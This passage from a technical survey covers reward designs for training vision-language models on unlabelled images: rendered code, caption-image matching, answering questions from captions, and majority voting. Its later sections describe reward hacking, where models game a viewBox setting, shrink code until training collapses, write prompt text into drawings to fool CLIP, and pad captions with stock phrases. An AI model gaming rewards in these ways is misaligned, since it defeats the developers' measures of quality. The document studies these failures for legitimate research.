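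Jiang and colleagues conclude that training image understanding and generation together helps both. In a pilot experiment, joint training did better than training each task separately, merging two separately trained models, or alternating between tasks. In their main experiment, reinforcement learning on image generation alone reached 75.1 on GenEval, about two points less than the full method. But the full method also includes more training, because it trains on each task separately after the joint stage. On WeMath, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the model scored 14.0 after the joint stage alone, 15.8 after training on multiple-choice questions alone, and 21.1 after both in sequence. The higher final score could come as much from the additional examples as from any benefit that learning to generate images brings to understanding them.

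## Redrawing the image from code

Stable Diffusion 3 draws lettering badly, and the model that Yan and colleagues trained with it became worse at reading documents. For charts, web pages and logos, an ordinary program can draw the image instead. The vision-language model writes code to reproduce the original image, the program renders it, and the reward again measures how closely the result matches the original. The code can be a Python script for the plotting library Matplotlib, HTML for a web browser, or SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that lists shapes with their coordinates and colours.

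### What changes when a program draws

The same code always produces the same picture, as long as the rendering software stays the same and the code uses no random numbers. Any difference between two pictures then comes from the code, whereas with a diffusion generator, two captions can earn different rewards because of the starting noise. *RULER* (2026), which trains models to write SVG from text prompts, renders all outputs with one version of the program CairoSVG, at 512 × 512 pixels on a white background.

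Code also contains exact values. A script that draws a bar chart has to include the height of every bar, so a user can copy the numbers out or correct one of them.

Invalid code produces an error, so the training program can withhold the reward without comparing any images. Matplotlib code with a missing bracket, for example, won't run, whereas a diffusion generator will draw something from even a muddled sentence.

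The renderer isn't trained on captioned images, so using it removes the largest source of human labelling in the original loop. Some supervision remains, because the model learned to write code from human examples, and a learned judge may still score how closely the rendered image matches the original.

Training still needs a policy gradient, even though some renderers, such as DiffVG, can pass gradients back from the picture to the coordinates of a shape (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*). A language model writes those coordinates as sampled tokens, which block the gradient just as the words of a caption do.

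### One wrong bar

An exact renderer doesn't guarantee an accurate reward. Suppose an 800 × 600 pixel chart has four black bars on a white background, with values of 30, 50, 45 and 60. Each bar is 80 pixels wide, and each unit of value adds 5 pixels of height. If the model reads the second value as 40 instead of 50, its bar is 50 pixels too short. That changes 50 × 80 = 4,000 of the 480,000 pixels, or 0.8% of the picture.

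A simple similarity score is 1 minus the mean squared error (MSE), with black as 0 and white as 1. Leaving aside the axes and labels, which are the same in the first three pictures, the scores are:

| Rendered picture | Values in the code | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chart | 30, 50, 45, 60 | 1.000 |
| One wrong value | 30, 40, 45, 60 | 0.992 |
| Correct values, dark grey bars | 30, 50, 45, 60 | 0.986 |
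| Blank page | None | 0.846 |

The chart with the wrong value scores 0.992, although the second value is off by a fifth and is now below the third. It scores higher than a chart with correct data whose bars are 30% lighter, because the wrong shade affects all 74,000 pixels in the bars. *Chart2SVG* (2026) also objects to perceptual rewards for charts because a small geometric error can change the data while the picture stays similar overall. CLIP and DINO, which reduce the whole picture to one embedding, are unlikely to do much better with bar heights.

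GRPO could still correct the error if the eight scripts differ only in that one value. The gap of 0.008 then determines their order, and normalisation turns it into a full-size advantage. With a diffusion generator, a gap that small would probably be noise, but here it reflects a real difference between the scripts. In practice, the scripts will also differ in fonts, colours and margins, which can easily outweigh one bar. A more direct reward would compare the numbers in the code with the chart's true data, but someone would have to supply that data for every training image.

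A prose description makes the problem worse. Suppose the model describes the chart in a paragraph, FLUX redraws it, and DINO compares the two pictures. The paragraph can give the second value as 50, but FLUX has no procedure for drawing a bar exactly 50 units high, and it may garble the labels that identify the bar. The description that gives 40 could easily earn the higher reward. Training this way might teach the model to mention the chart's type, colours and number of bars, but it would do little to teach it to read the values correctly.

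### Reasoning, rendering and feedback

*Learning Only with Images* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RRVF (Reasoning-Rendering-Visual-Feedback), which trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B on charts and web pages by rendering the code it writes and comparing the result with the original image. The method relies on the idea that checking whether two pictures match is much easier than writing the code for one of them. It also accepts any code that draws the right picture, whereas supervised training penalises a correct script for differing from the reference script.

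The model writes out its reasoning about the image and produces a first script. A tool runs the script, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares the result with the original and describes the differences in words. The smaller model then revises its code, taking at most four turns, including the final answer. In one published example, the first version of a pie chart did not show one slice pulled out from the rest. The second version did but had the wrong colours, and the third corrected them. The similarity score rose from 75 to 83 to 85.

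The 72B model also scores the final picture, so a learned judge determines the visual part of the reward:

R = 0.2 · R_vision + 0.8 · R_format + 1.0 · R_tool

R_vision is the judge's similarity score. R_format penalises code that doesn't run and answers that don't follow the required structure. R_tool gives one third of a point for each successful use of the rendering tool, up to 1. It is also 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.95, so a model that gets the picture right early doesn't need more turns.

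Chen and colleagues call the visual score the primary component, but it has the smallest weight. Suppose one attempt uses the tool twice and reaches a similarity of 0.9, while another uses it three times and reaches only 0.6. If both earn a format reward of 1, then adding the visual, format and tool-use terms gives the first 0.18 + 0.80 + 0.67 = 1.65 and the second 0.12 + 0.80 + 1.00 = 1.92. GRPO would reinforce the attempt with the worse picture. This matters mostly early in training. Once all eight attempts in a group follow the format and use the tool three times, only the visual score differs between them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels its low weight.

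The judge takes a lot of compute, running on eight A100 graphics cards, as many as the training itself used. It may also miss small errors, since nothing in the method requires it to give a lower score when one bar in a chart is slightly too short.

### Charts and web pages

For charts, Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1,800 images from ChartMimic, a benchmark for turning charts into code, and tested it on another 600. During testing, the model wrote its code in one pass, without the tool or any feedback. They compared it with a copy of the same model trained on ChartMimic images paired with reference code.

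| ChartMimic score | Before training | Supervised training | RRVF | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs | 68.83 | 69.00 | 97.83 | 83.83 |
| Text | 30.01 | 56.97 | 62.47 | 34.44 |
| Layout | 55.79 | 63.60 | 80.97 | 61.71 |
| Chart type | 36.50 | 60.53 | 53.56 | 45.49 |
| Colour | 26.91 | 51.89 | 46.41 | 35.12 |
| GPT-4o's rating | 39.04 | 62.09 | 67.87 | 50.41 |
| Overall | 38.17 | 60.17 | 64.36 | 47.30 |

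RRVF's clearest advantage is reliability. Almost all of its scripts ran, compared with 69% after supervised training, which was barely better than the original model. This is consistent with RRVF's reward, which directly penalised broken code. Supervised training rewards each matching token, so a script can match the reference almost everywhere and still fail because of one mistake.

The supervised model did better on chart type and colour, even though nearly a third of its scripts failed. If failed scripts score zero in these averages, the supervised model's overall score on the charts that ran was about 87, compared with about 66 for RRVF. Part of that gap may be because the charts that ran were easier. Still, it suggests that RRVF's lead comes from drawing more charts, and that the supervised model's charts were closer to the originals when its scripts ran. None of the four scores for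 text, layout, chart type and colour directly measures whether the plotted values are correct.

A second benchmark, Plot2Code, has 132 charts that neither model had trained on. The share of scripts that ran fell to 49% for the supervised model, below the original model's 70%, but stayed at 96% for RRVF. This is good evidence that RRVF's reliability carries over to other charts. RRVF did less well on accuracy. Among scripts that ran, it had the lowest text score, at 41.5 compared with 43.9 for the supervised model and 50.8 for the original, and the lowest GPT-4o rating.

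Chen and colleagues reply that a model whose code fails more often is scored on an easier set of charts. Suppose RRVF's code ran on every chart where the original model's did, and matched its text score of 50.8 there. By a rough calculation, RRVF would then have to score only about 16 on the additional charts to bring its average down to the reported figure. Those charts would have to be very hard, so RRVF may have made the code for some charts less accurate while making it run for more of them.

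The Plot2Code results also weaken the claim that the student surpassed its judge. On ChartMimic, RRVF scored 64.36 overall and the 72B judge scored 47.30. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does more than copy the judge's ability. But on Plot2Code the judge scored higher for text, 56.7 to 39.9, and received a higher GPT-4o rating. RRVF's advantage over the judge may therefore be specific to the kind of chart used in training.

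When training on charts, the model at first made so many formatting errors in its tool calls that it couldn't learn from the feedback. So Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,913 example dialogues that GPT-4o wrote using simpler charts from another dataset. The dialogues taught the tool format but also contained working plotting code. The published results don't include a model trained on the dialogues alone, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

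Web pages needed no such preparation, which makes them a cleaner test of learning from images alone. After training on 2,000 screenshots from the WebSight dataset, the model's CLIP similarity on 500 other pages rose from 83.50 to 88.29, and GPT-4o's rating rose from 84.17 to 91.50. GPT-4o was not the judge during training, so the model can't have improved just by learning what GPT-4o rates highly. However, the comparison doesn't include a supervised model, and GPT-4o was told to ignore missing pictures and icons.

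### Vector graphics

Rodriguez and colleagues apply the same loop to SVG, but score the results with automatic measures instead of a learned judge's overall verdict. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL on 1.7 million images paired with SVG code. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 16,000 images, with 64 attempts at each, so CairoSVG rendered about a million drawings.

Rendering an SVG takes little compute, but training still took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs, or roughly 2,300 GPU-hours. Much of that probably went into generating the SVG code, since every training image had a reference SVG of more than 500 tokens. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and it has no KL penalty. They found that the penalty slowed learning and suggest that SVG's strict syntax already limits what the model can write.

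The reward is a weighted sum of several measures. One compares pixels after giving both pictures the same average brightness and contrast, and another is DreamSim. Further versions of both measures compare only the edges in the pictures. The last part discourages long code:

R_len = 1 − (max(0, L − L_ref/2) / L_ref)²

L is the length of the model's code, and L_ref is the length of the reference code. For a reference of 1,000 tokens, the reward is 1 for an output of 500 tokens, 0.75 for 1,000, and 0 for 1,500. This length reward requires a reference SVG for every image, although Rodriguez and colleagues describe this stage as free of SVG supervision.

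The table gives their results for the 7B model on 500 difficult images:

| Training | MSE (lower is better) | DINO similarity | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.10 | 78.00 | 33.80 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.23 | 81.12 | 26.32 |
| Supervised only | 8.60 | 93.00 | 16.58 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 4.42 | 96.12 | 10.41 |

Reinforcement learning roughly halved the pixel error left by supervised training. Pixel error overlaps with the reward. So does DINO similarity, because the reward includes DreamSim, which uses a version of DINO. LPIPS, which was not part of the reward, also improved. Reinforcement learning without supervised training gave much worse results because the model rarely wrote SVGs good enough to reinforce.

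On images unlike those used in training, the results were mixed. For emoji, the 7B model's pixel error fell from 6.39 to 4.93, but its SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and dark, worsened from 81.85 to 73.87. For icons, DINO similarity rose from 85.22 to 90.04, while pixel error and SSIM got worse. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the result for icons to thin black lines, which produce a large pixel error when slightly out of place.

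The choice of similarity measure made little difference. In tests of seven rewards on the 3B model, the best MSE ranged from 4.50 to 4.90, and DINO similarity from 95.6 to 96.0. The choice mattered much more in CycleCap. A likely reason is that SVG code, unlike a caption, can specify a shape's exact position, so the model can correct errors in position.

Useful SVG code has to be easy to edit as well as match the image closely. LIVE, an older program that fits shapes to an image by optimisation, reached an MSE of 2.22, better than any of the trained models. But its files were more than 18,000 tokens longer than the references, which makes them hard to edit.

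### Shortcuts and repairs

Rodriguez and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking, in which their models raised the reward without drawing better pictures. The first involved the viewBox, an SVG setting that defines the drawing's range of coordinates. The training program used the viewBox to set the size of the rendered picture, then resized the original to match. The model learned to write a viewBox of 1 × 1, which left almost no detail to compare. The researchers fixed this by always rendering at the original image's size.

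The length reward caused the second failure. The model's SVGs kept getting shorter until training collapsed. Under the formula, when the reference has 1,000 tokens, an SVG of 100 tokens earns the same full reward as one of 500, so the length reward doesn't stop the code from shrinking. Rodriguez and colleagues tried giving a reward of −1 to any output below half the reference length. They found training more stable when they started the length reward at a weight of only 0.1 and increased it gradually.

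The third shortcut appeared when the model drew from a text prompt and CLIP scored the result against that prompt. The model wrote the prompt into the picture instead of drawing the object, which raised the score because CLIP's embedding of an image reflects the words visible in it. Rodriguez and colleagues removed text elements before rendering and added a larger model as a second judge. Removing text elements also removes legitimate lettering, and a model could still draw letters as shapes. In *RULER*, Qwen3-VL-8B instead scores each drawing on six criteria, which require the drawing to show the concept visually and penalise written hints. *Reason-SVG* (2025) scores the model's written reasoning as well as the validity of the code, the match with the prompt and the appearance of the drawing. Writing a description into the drawing should not help when the reward compares the drawing with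 an original image, unless the original contains the same words.

If the reward doesn't limit length, the model can learn to write needlessly long code. *RefineSVG* (2026) reports that its model added redundant shapes during reinforcement learning, which made the code longer without improving the picture, so it added a reward for efficient code. *Chart2SVG* penalises unnecessary length to discourage the model from drawing the same shapes repeatedly.

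A judge that counts mistakes can also push a model towards simpler drawings. *GVR-Coder* (2026) gives a drawing a visual reward of (6 − number of defects) / 6, with a minimum of 0. A detailed diagram with three misplaced labels earns 0.5, while a nearly empty one without visible defects earns 1. To counter this, *GVR-Coder* adds a reward for having about as many shapes and lines as the reference code. This again requires paired data, and a model could earn the reward by adding useless shapes.

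*Back2Struct* (2026), which turns images of diagrams into editable SVG, avoids a separate length reward. It multiplies the visual reward by 1 if the code renders and by 0 if it doesn't, so code that runs on without ending gets no reward. A baseline pushes the reward for blank or sparse pictures towards zero. Without it, the blank page in the bar-chart example would score 0.846, because most of the chart is white. Subtracting 0.846 from every score would leave the blank page with 0, the correct chart with 0.154 and the chart with one wrong value with 0.146. This correction removes the reward for drawing nothing but barely penalises the wrong bar.

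## Rewards from the image without redrawing it

In the bar-chart example, a script that gives the second value as 40 instead of 50 loses less than 1% of the visual reward. A program could instead generate a multiple-choice question about the second bar for a language model to answer from a written description of the chart. A description with the wrong value would earn no reward. This check needs no image generator or renderer.

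Researchers have tried three alternatives to redrawing the image. A matching model can score the caption against the image, a language model can answer questions from the caption, or a program can check whether the model's answer is consistent with its other answers. None of these depends on what a generator can draw, but each can reward the wrong thing in a different way.

### Matching the caption to its image

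In *VLRM*, Dzabraev, Kunitsyn and Ivanyuta (2024) fine-tuned the captioner BLIP-2 on uncaptioned frames from 9.5 million YouTube videos. Most of the reward comes from BLIP2-ITM, a model from the same family that takes an image and a caption together as input and scores whether they match. More detailed captions usually score higher, so the researchers expected the captioner to learn to add detail. The matching model itself learned from image-text pairs, so, as with reconstruction, only the fine-tuning data are free of captions.

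Each token tₖ of a caption y for image x earns this reward:

R(tₖ) = ITM(x, y) + (1/n) Σⱼ log p_ref(tⱼ) − E − Σ_{s≥k} (Bₛ + Dₛ)

The second term is the average log-probability of the caption's n tokens under a frozen language model, which favours natural sentences. E is 1 if the caption never ends, and 0 otherwise. Bₛ is 1 if token s belongs to a banned phrase, and Dₛ is 1 if it repeats an earlier word, with exceptions for colours, prepositions and articles. The last sum starts at token k, so a penalty affects only the token that incurs it and the tokens before it. If a caption begins "an image of a gold car", the first three words lose 3, 2 and 1 points, while "a gold car" loses none. In CycleCap, by contrast, every token of a caption receives the same advantage.

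Dzabraev and colleagues had CLIP rank the images in COCO's test split against each caption, and measured the share of captions for which the right image came first. The original BLIP-2 scored 51.7% and the fine-tuned version 90.5%. The new captions clearly contain more distinguishing detail, but this score is a poor measure of quality, since captions written by people reached only 47.1%. After about 700 updates, the researchers could no longer tell by reading which version of the model wrote better captions, although the retrieval score kept rising until 5,000 updates.

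The banned phrases show how the captioner exploited the matching model. It learned to begin captions with "an image of" or "a camera shot of", which raised the score without adding information. It also stated the year a picture was taken and what people in a silent frame were talking about. Such phrases are common in web captions, which may be why the matching model rewarded them. Dzabraev and colleagues penalized only the phrases they had found and listed, so the penalty doesn't cover any they missed.

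A retrieval version of the model, VLRM-RS, also receives a self-retrieval reward, which depends on whether the caption picks out its own image from a batch. CLIP compares every image in the batch with every caption. The program then multiplies two probabilities, that of choosing this image given the caption and that of choosing this caption given the image. It standardises the product across the batch to get Φ, and replaces the matching score with:

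ITM(x, y) + 0.3 · Φ

The details this reward encourages depend on the other images in the batch. If no other photograph shows a gold car, "a gold car" is enough to identify the picture, and mentioning the stop sign adds little. Mentioning the sign becomes useful when another photograph shows a similar car in a garage, because it helps distinguish the two.

VLRM-RS reached 93.2% on the retrieval test, but its captions read like strings of keywords. One caption of a person washing a car ends with "garage automotive services NSW stock photo". Dzabraev and colleagues had also removed the naturalness term from this version, and they attribute the unnatural language to its absence. The self-retrieval reward may still have contributed, because a rare tag can help CLIP find an image even if it is meaningless to a human reader. A retrieval reward also tended to make captions less faithful to the image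 in *No Detail Left Behind*.

### Answering questions from the caption

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, reward a caption for being useful to a reader who can't see the image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B writes the caption. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model without vision, then uses the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward is the share of correct answers:

R(y) = (1/N) Σₖ 1[ L(y, qₖ) = aₖ ]

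L(y, qₖ) is the language model's answer to question qₖ after reading caption y, and aₖ is the correct answer. The bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the captions of the same image as usual.

The program draws N questions at random, with repeats, and shuffles the options each time, because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. Asking only one question made the reward noisier. The captioner averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks with N = 1, 48.4 with N = 4 and 48.3 with N = 8.

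The table compares the trained captioner with the original and a much larger model. The coverage and factuality scores come from *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that extends the method to video.

| Captioner | Average of 11 benchmarks | ChartQA | InfoVQA | Coverage | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9 | 65.6 | 40.2 | 59.3 | 79.3 |
| The same model after CapRL | 48.3 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
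| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.3 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 69.7 | 83.8 |

The trained 3B model matched the 72B model's average score, with its largest gains on charts and infographics. Unified-GRPO with Stable Diffusion 3 as the decoder had made the same 3B model worse at reading documents, so removing the generator seems to have helped with this kind of image. But the tests differ. Yan and colleagues asked the model about the image directly, whereas Xing and colleagues used Prism, a framework in which a language model answers benchmark questions from the caption alone.

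Prism closely resembles the training reward, and its reader was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same model used in the reward. The captioner may therefore have learned to write captions that suit this particular reader. Xing and colleagues found stronger evidence by training new vision-language models on the captions. They replaced the captions in the ShareGPT4V dataset with ones from the trained captioner. A model trained on the new captions averaged 58.7 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 56.7 for a model trained on the originals. With images from another dataset, DenseFusion, the average rose from 57.1 to 59.9. These gains would be unlikely if the captioner had only learned to suit one reader.

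The coverage score, which measures how much of the image a caption describes, rose by 14.4 points, while factuality rose by only 1.2. This fits how the reward works. Omitting a detail lowers the reward if one of the questions is about it, but inventing a detail lowers the reward only if it leads the reader to answer a question wrongly. This reward would probably not penalize the invented engine in the gold car either.

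### Why the captions need a length limit

Since any additional detail might answer a question, the captioner can raise its reward by writing more. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the reward:

R_total = R + α · R_format + β · R_len

R_format checks the timestamps in video captions. R_len is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. Without R_len, captions kept growing during training, and the program cut off more than 30% of them. With it, caption length stabilized, scores on the video benchmarks stayed about the same, and caption generation became about 9% faster.

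However, the 2,048-token limit is generous, at roughly 1,500 English words, so the term prevents extremely long captions but doesn't discourage padding in captions of ordinary length.

The video results also suggest that accuracy fell. On CaReBench's object test, the captions covered 54.8% of the reference content, up from 29.9%, but their precision, the share of their own content judged correct, fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues argue that the references omit many valid details, though they accept that longer captions also bring some hallucinations. On Dream-1K, where they had Gemini-3-Flash write denser references, precision still fell from 89.4% to 82.3%.

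Xing and colleagues also tested two judges that score the whole caption instead of using a set of questions. UnifiedReward, a model trained to score outputs, gave higher scores to short captions, and the captioner's average on the 11 benchmarks fell to 38.4, below its average before training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave higher scores to long captions, so the captioner learned to pad them, and the average reached only 42.5.

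### Where the questions and answers come from

The method that Yang and colleagues call "reference-free" needs no reference captions, but every training image needs at least one question with a correct answer. For CapRL, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions and answers. Xing and colleagues kept a question only if a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, which left about 75,000 images. For CapRL++, the question writers included two stronger models, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Gemini-3-Flash.

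CapRL therefore trains on paired data, because each image is stored with questions and answers, even though a model wrote them. That much larger model processed every training image to generate them, so the captioner learns indirectly from what it extracted. CycleCap, by contrast, trains on images alone.

CapRL needs no human annotators and few questions per image. In an experiment with 20,000 images, training with one question per image raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and training with two or three raised it to 48.5.

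The filter also limits what the captioner can learn. The captioner itself checks the questions before its training, so every remaining question is one it could already answer from the image. CapRL thus mainly teaches it to write down what it can already recognize. If the 72B model gives a wrong answer, the filter removes the question unless the 3B model makes the same mistake. The two models are from the same family, so they may well share some mistakes.

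### Agreement with the model's own answers

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, do without an answer key. Their method, MM-UPT, has Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer a question about an image several times. A program extracts the final answer aᵢ from each response and takes the most common answer, a*, as correct:

Rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = a*, and 0 otherwise

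GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. The method suits questions with short answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. It can't score long captions, because two captions almost never match word for word. A later version of the paper, *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT*, presents the method as a third stage of training, after supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning.

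Wei and colleagues trained the model on three collections of mathematical problems with diagrams, hiding the answers. They also tested a version in which the model wrote its own questions from the images. The table gives the average score on four tests of mathematical reasoning about images. The original model averaged 49.47.

| Training images | Correct answers as reward | Majority vote, original questions | Majority vote, questions written from the image |
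|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.22 | 51.23 | 52.32 |
| GeoQA | 51.65 | 51.97 | 52.67 |
| MMR1 | 53.17 | 53.17 | 52.16 |

Majority voting came close to training with the correct answers, and slightly surpassed it on GeoQA. Training also worked without the human questions, averaging 52.4 across the three runs with questions written from the image and 52.1 with the original ones. This version comes much closer than CapRL to learning from images alone, although people had chosen the images for teaching or testing mathematics.

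The gains weren't universal, as the score on MathVerse, one of the four tests, fell from 43.83 to 42.46 after training on Geometry3K. When Wei and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on responses chosen by majority vote, the average reached only 49.75 to 49.97.

Voting can improve a model because a majority is often more reliable than a single response. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of seven independent responses will be right 71% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 29% of the time. Training on the vote therefore tends to improve answers to questions that the model usually gets right and to worsen the others. Average accuracy rises as long as most of the training questions are ones the model usually gets right.

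### How a vote reinforces a shared error

Suppose a photograph shows four boats in a harbour, and the model often mistakes a reflection for a fifth. In eight responses, it answers "five" five times, "four" twice and "six" once. The table compares the advantages GRPO would calculate from the vote with those from the correct answer.

| Answer | Responses | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the correct answer |
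|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Four (correct) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| Six | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote makes the wrong answer more likely and both correct responses less likely. At the next attempt, perhaps seven of the eight responses will be "five". Once all eight agree, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the question contributes nothing more to the policy gradient and the error remains.

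More samples don't help, because they all come from the same image encoder and weights, so the reflection misleads most of them in the same way. A larger group only makes the wrong answer more certain to win the vote. Reconstruction might catch this error if the generator could draw an exact number of boats, since the redrawn harbour would have one too many.

### A proposer, a solver and a generator

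Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) use a similar vote in *Ask, Solve, Generate* to train unified multimodal models on 10,000 unlabeled images. They freeze the original model and add three LoRA adapters: a proposer that writes questions about an image, a solver that answers them, and a generator that draws pictures. Training alternates between three steps of answering questions and two steps of drawing.

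In an answering step, the proposer writes three questions about an image. The solver answers each one seven times, with a differently worded instruction each time. The solver then trains on the question that earned the proposer the highest reward. Its reward depends mainly on whether its answer matches its most common answer.

The proposer should ask questions that are difficult but not impossible. Disagreement between the seven answers is one sign of difficulty, but often all seven agree even though the solver is unsure. Thawkar and colleagues therefore also measure the uncertainty of each token in the answer:

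Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ,ᵥ ln pₜ,ᵥ

Here pₜ,ᵥ is the probability of word v at position t. Suppose the solver always chooses its most probable answer to the question about the boats. If it gives "five" a probability of 0.6 and "four" a probability of 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. All seven answers would be "five" in both cases, but the higher entropy in the first shows that the solver was much less sure. The method takes the highest entropy among the first five tokens, ranks it against those of recent questions, and gives the proposer a higher reward for a higher rank.

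Thawkar and colleagues found that the solver's level of agreement with itself looked the same whether it was consistently right or consistently wrong, but its token entropy was substantially higher when it was wrong. They use entropy only to choose questions, and still reward the solver for agreeing with itself. Favouring questions with high entropy may therefore lead the solver to practise on questions where its usual answer is wrong.

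The drawing steps do involve redrawing the image, but they train the generator and not the captioner. The solver describes a source image, and the generator draws three pictures from the description. The solver then answers the same questions about the source image and about each new picture. The question-fidelity score is the average match between the two sets of answers:

S_fid = (1/M) Σⱼ m(âⱼ, aⱼ)

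M is the number of questions, aⱼ is the answer for the source image, and âⱼ is the answer for the new picture. The match m weights how well the answers correspond by 0.7 and how consistently the solver answered by 0.3. So if the source shows two cars and the solver always counts three in the new picture, that question can still score about 0.3.

A caption cycle checks the picture as a whole. The solver describes the new picture, and a frozen model compares this caption with the one the generator started from. That comparison supplies half of the score S_cyc, and the similarity between the new picture and the original caption supplies the other half. The generator's full reward is:

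R_g = 0.65 · S_fid + 0.20 · S_cyc + 0.10 · S_div − 0.20 · S_ctr

S_div rewards variety among the three pictures, and S_ctr penalises contradictory answers to yes-or-no questions.

### Results on three architectures

Thawkar and colleagues applied the method to three models that generate images in different ways. BLIP3o-8B uses diffusion. BAGEL uses rectified flow, which also starts from noise but learns a straighter path to the image. VARGPT-v1.1 generates image tokens one after another.

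| Model | MMMU | MMBench | TextVQA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3o-8B | 50.6 → 52.8 | 83.5 → 86.1 | 83.1 → 85.2 | 84 → 87 |
| BAGEL | 55.3 → 58.8 | 85.0 → 87.1 | 86.0 → 88.5 | 82 → 85 |
| VARGPT-v1.1 | 48.6 → 51.6 | 81.0 → 83.7 | 82.0 → 84.8 | 53 → 56 |

Every score rose, and the gains in understanding were more consistent than those of Unified-GRPO, which had barely changed MMMU. TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, improved on all three models. Image generation improved most where the models had room to improve and the solver could check the result. For example, BLIP3o's score for drawing the right number of objects rose from 63 to 71. VARGPT almost entirely lacked the ability to place objects correctly, and the reward could do little to help, raising its score only from 13 to 15.

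The researchers then removed parts of the method from BLIP3o:

| Version | MMMU | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.6 | 84 |
| Full method | 52.8 | 87 |
| Without token entropy | 51.0 | 86 |
| Without agreement in the proposer's reward | 51.5 | 86 |
| Without question fidelity | 52.5 | 84 |
| Without the caption cycle | 52.3 | 85 |
| Answering steps only | 52.5 | 83 |
| Drawing steps only | 50.6 | 86 |

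Token entropy accounts for most of the gain on MMMU, and question fidelity accounts for all of the gain on GenEval. The caption cycle contributes less. Comparing answers therefore seems to train the generator better than comparing captions, probably because a question can ask about a single detail, such as a number or a colour, that hardly affects how similar two captions are.

Differences of one point on GenEval probably mean little. Training with answering steps alone left the generator's adapter unchanged, yet the score fell from 84 to 83. Either the solver's adapter also affects drawing, or the measurement varies by about a point. This weakens the claim that the two kinds of step help each other, since the full method beat training with drawing steps alone by just one point.

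### Whether training on agreement collapses

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself could learn to give the same answer every time while becoming less accurate. Neither experiment shows such a collapse at the settings the researchers chose. MM-UPT raised the average score on all three training sets, even though Wei and colleagues also trained the image encoder. In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, removing token entropy reduced the gains but left all the scores above the original model's.

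When Thawkar and colleagues updated all of BLIP3o's weights instead of small adapters, with the same data and rewards, every score they report fell below the original model's. MMMU dropped from 50.6 to 50.2 and GenEval from 84 to 83. They describe this small decline as specific to their setting. But training the adapters with the same reward had improved the scores, so limiting how much training can change the model appears to be part of why the method works.

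The length of training also matters. Thawkar and colleagues stopped after about 10,000 steps, when the rewards for image generation were still rising, so their results don't show what would happen once those rewards levelled off. A collapse doesn't show in the level of agreement, but a developer can check for one by regularly testing accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers.

### What these rewards detect that reconstruction misses

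| Reward | Required for each image | Can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching or retrieval | Nothing | Visible details that a generator can't draw | Stock phrases and unnatural language |
| Answering questions from the caption | Questions and correct answers | Exact values, lettering and absent objects | Long captions and false details that no question covers |
| Agreement between answers | Questions, which the model can write | Inconsistent reasoning and counting | Errors that most of the answers share |

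A question about who is in the gold car would reward a caption for correctly saying that there is no driver, even though that detail can lower the reconstruction reward. A question about a shop sign would reward an accurate transcription even if a generator could not draw the text. A matching model compares the caption with the original photograph, so it can also reward these details, but only to the extent that it can read small text or understand negative statements.

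Agreement between answers can serve as a reward for questions that a picture can hardly settle. A student model may describe a geometric diagram well enough for a program to redraw it exactly, yet still calculate one of its angles wrongly. The redrawn diagram would receive the full reward, whereas a vote among several calculations might expose the mistake.

Reconstruction doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which details matter. CapRL can reward a description of the lighting only if one of its questions is about lighting, while a redrawn picture reflects the lighting, layout and style together. One of CycleCap's largest gains was in describing an image's style, which questions about objects and numbers could easily have left out.

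## How the score can rise while the output gets worse

Scores based on redrawn pictures, matching models, questions or votes are all proxies, meaning measurable substitutes for what the developer wants, such as an accurate and useful caption. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without improving the output, or while making it worse.

### Why optimisation selects for error

It helps to split the score of a caption y into two parts:

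R(y) = Q(y) + E(y)

Q is the quality the developer wants. E is the error, which is positive when the caption scores higher than it should and negative when it scores lower.

Suppose a caption's score is its quality plus an error, and the two vary independently among captions of one photograph, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. If a program picks the highest-scoring of eight captions, its score will be about 0.060 above the mean on average. Only half of that lead is quality, and the rest is error, because captions whose errors raise their scores are more likely to win. If the error's standard deviation were twice that of the quality, only a fifth of the lead would be quality.

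Training repeats this selection many times. In an idealised version, it multiplies each caption's original probability P₀ by a factor that grows with the reward:

P_t(y) ∝ P₀(y) · exp(t · R(y))

Here t measures how far training has gone. The average score and the average quality then change at these rates:

dE[R]/dt = Var(R)

dE[Q]/dt = Var(Q) + Cov(Q, E)

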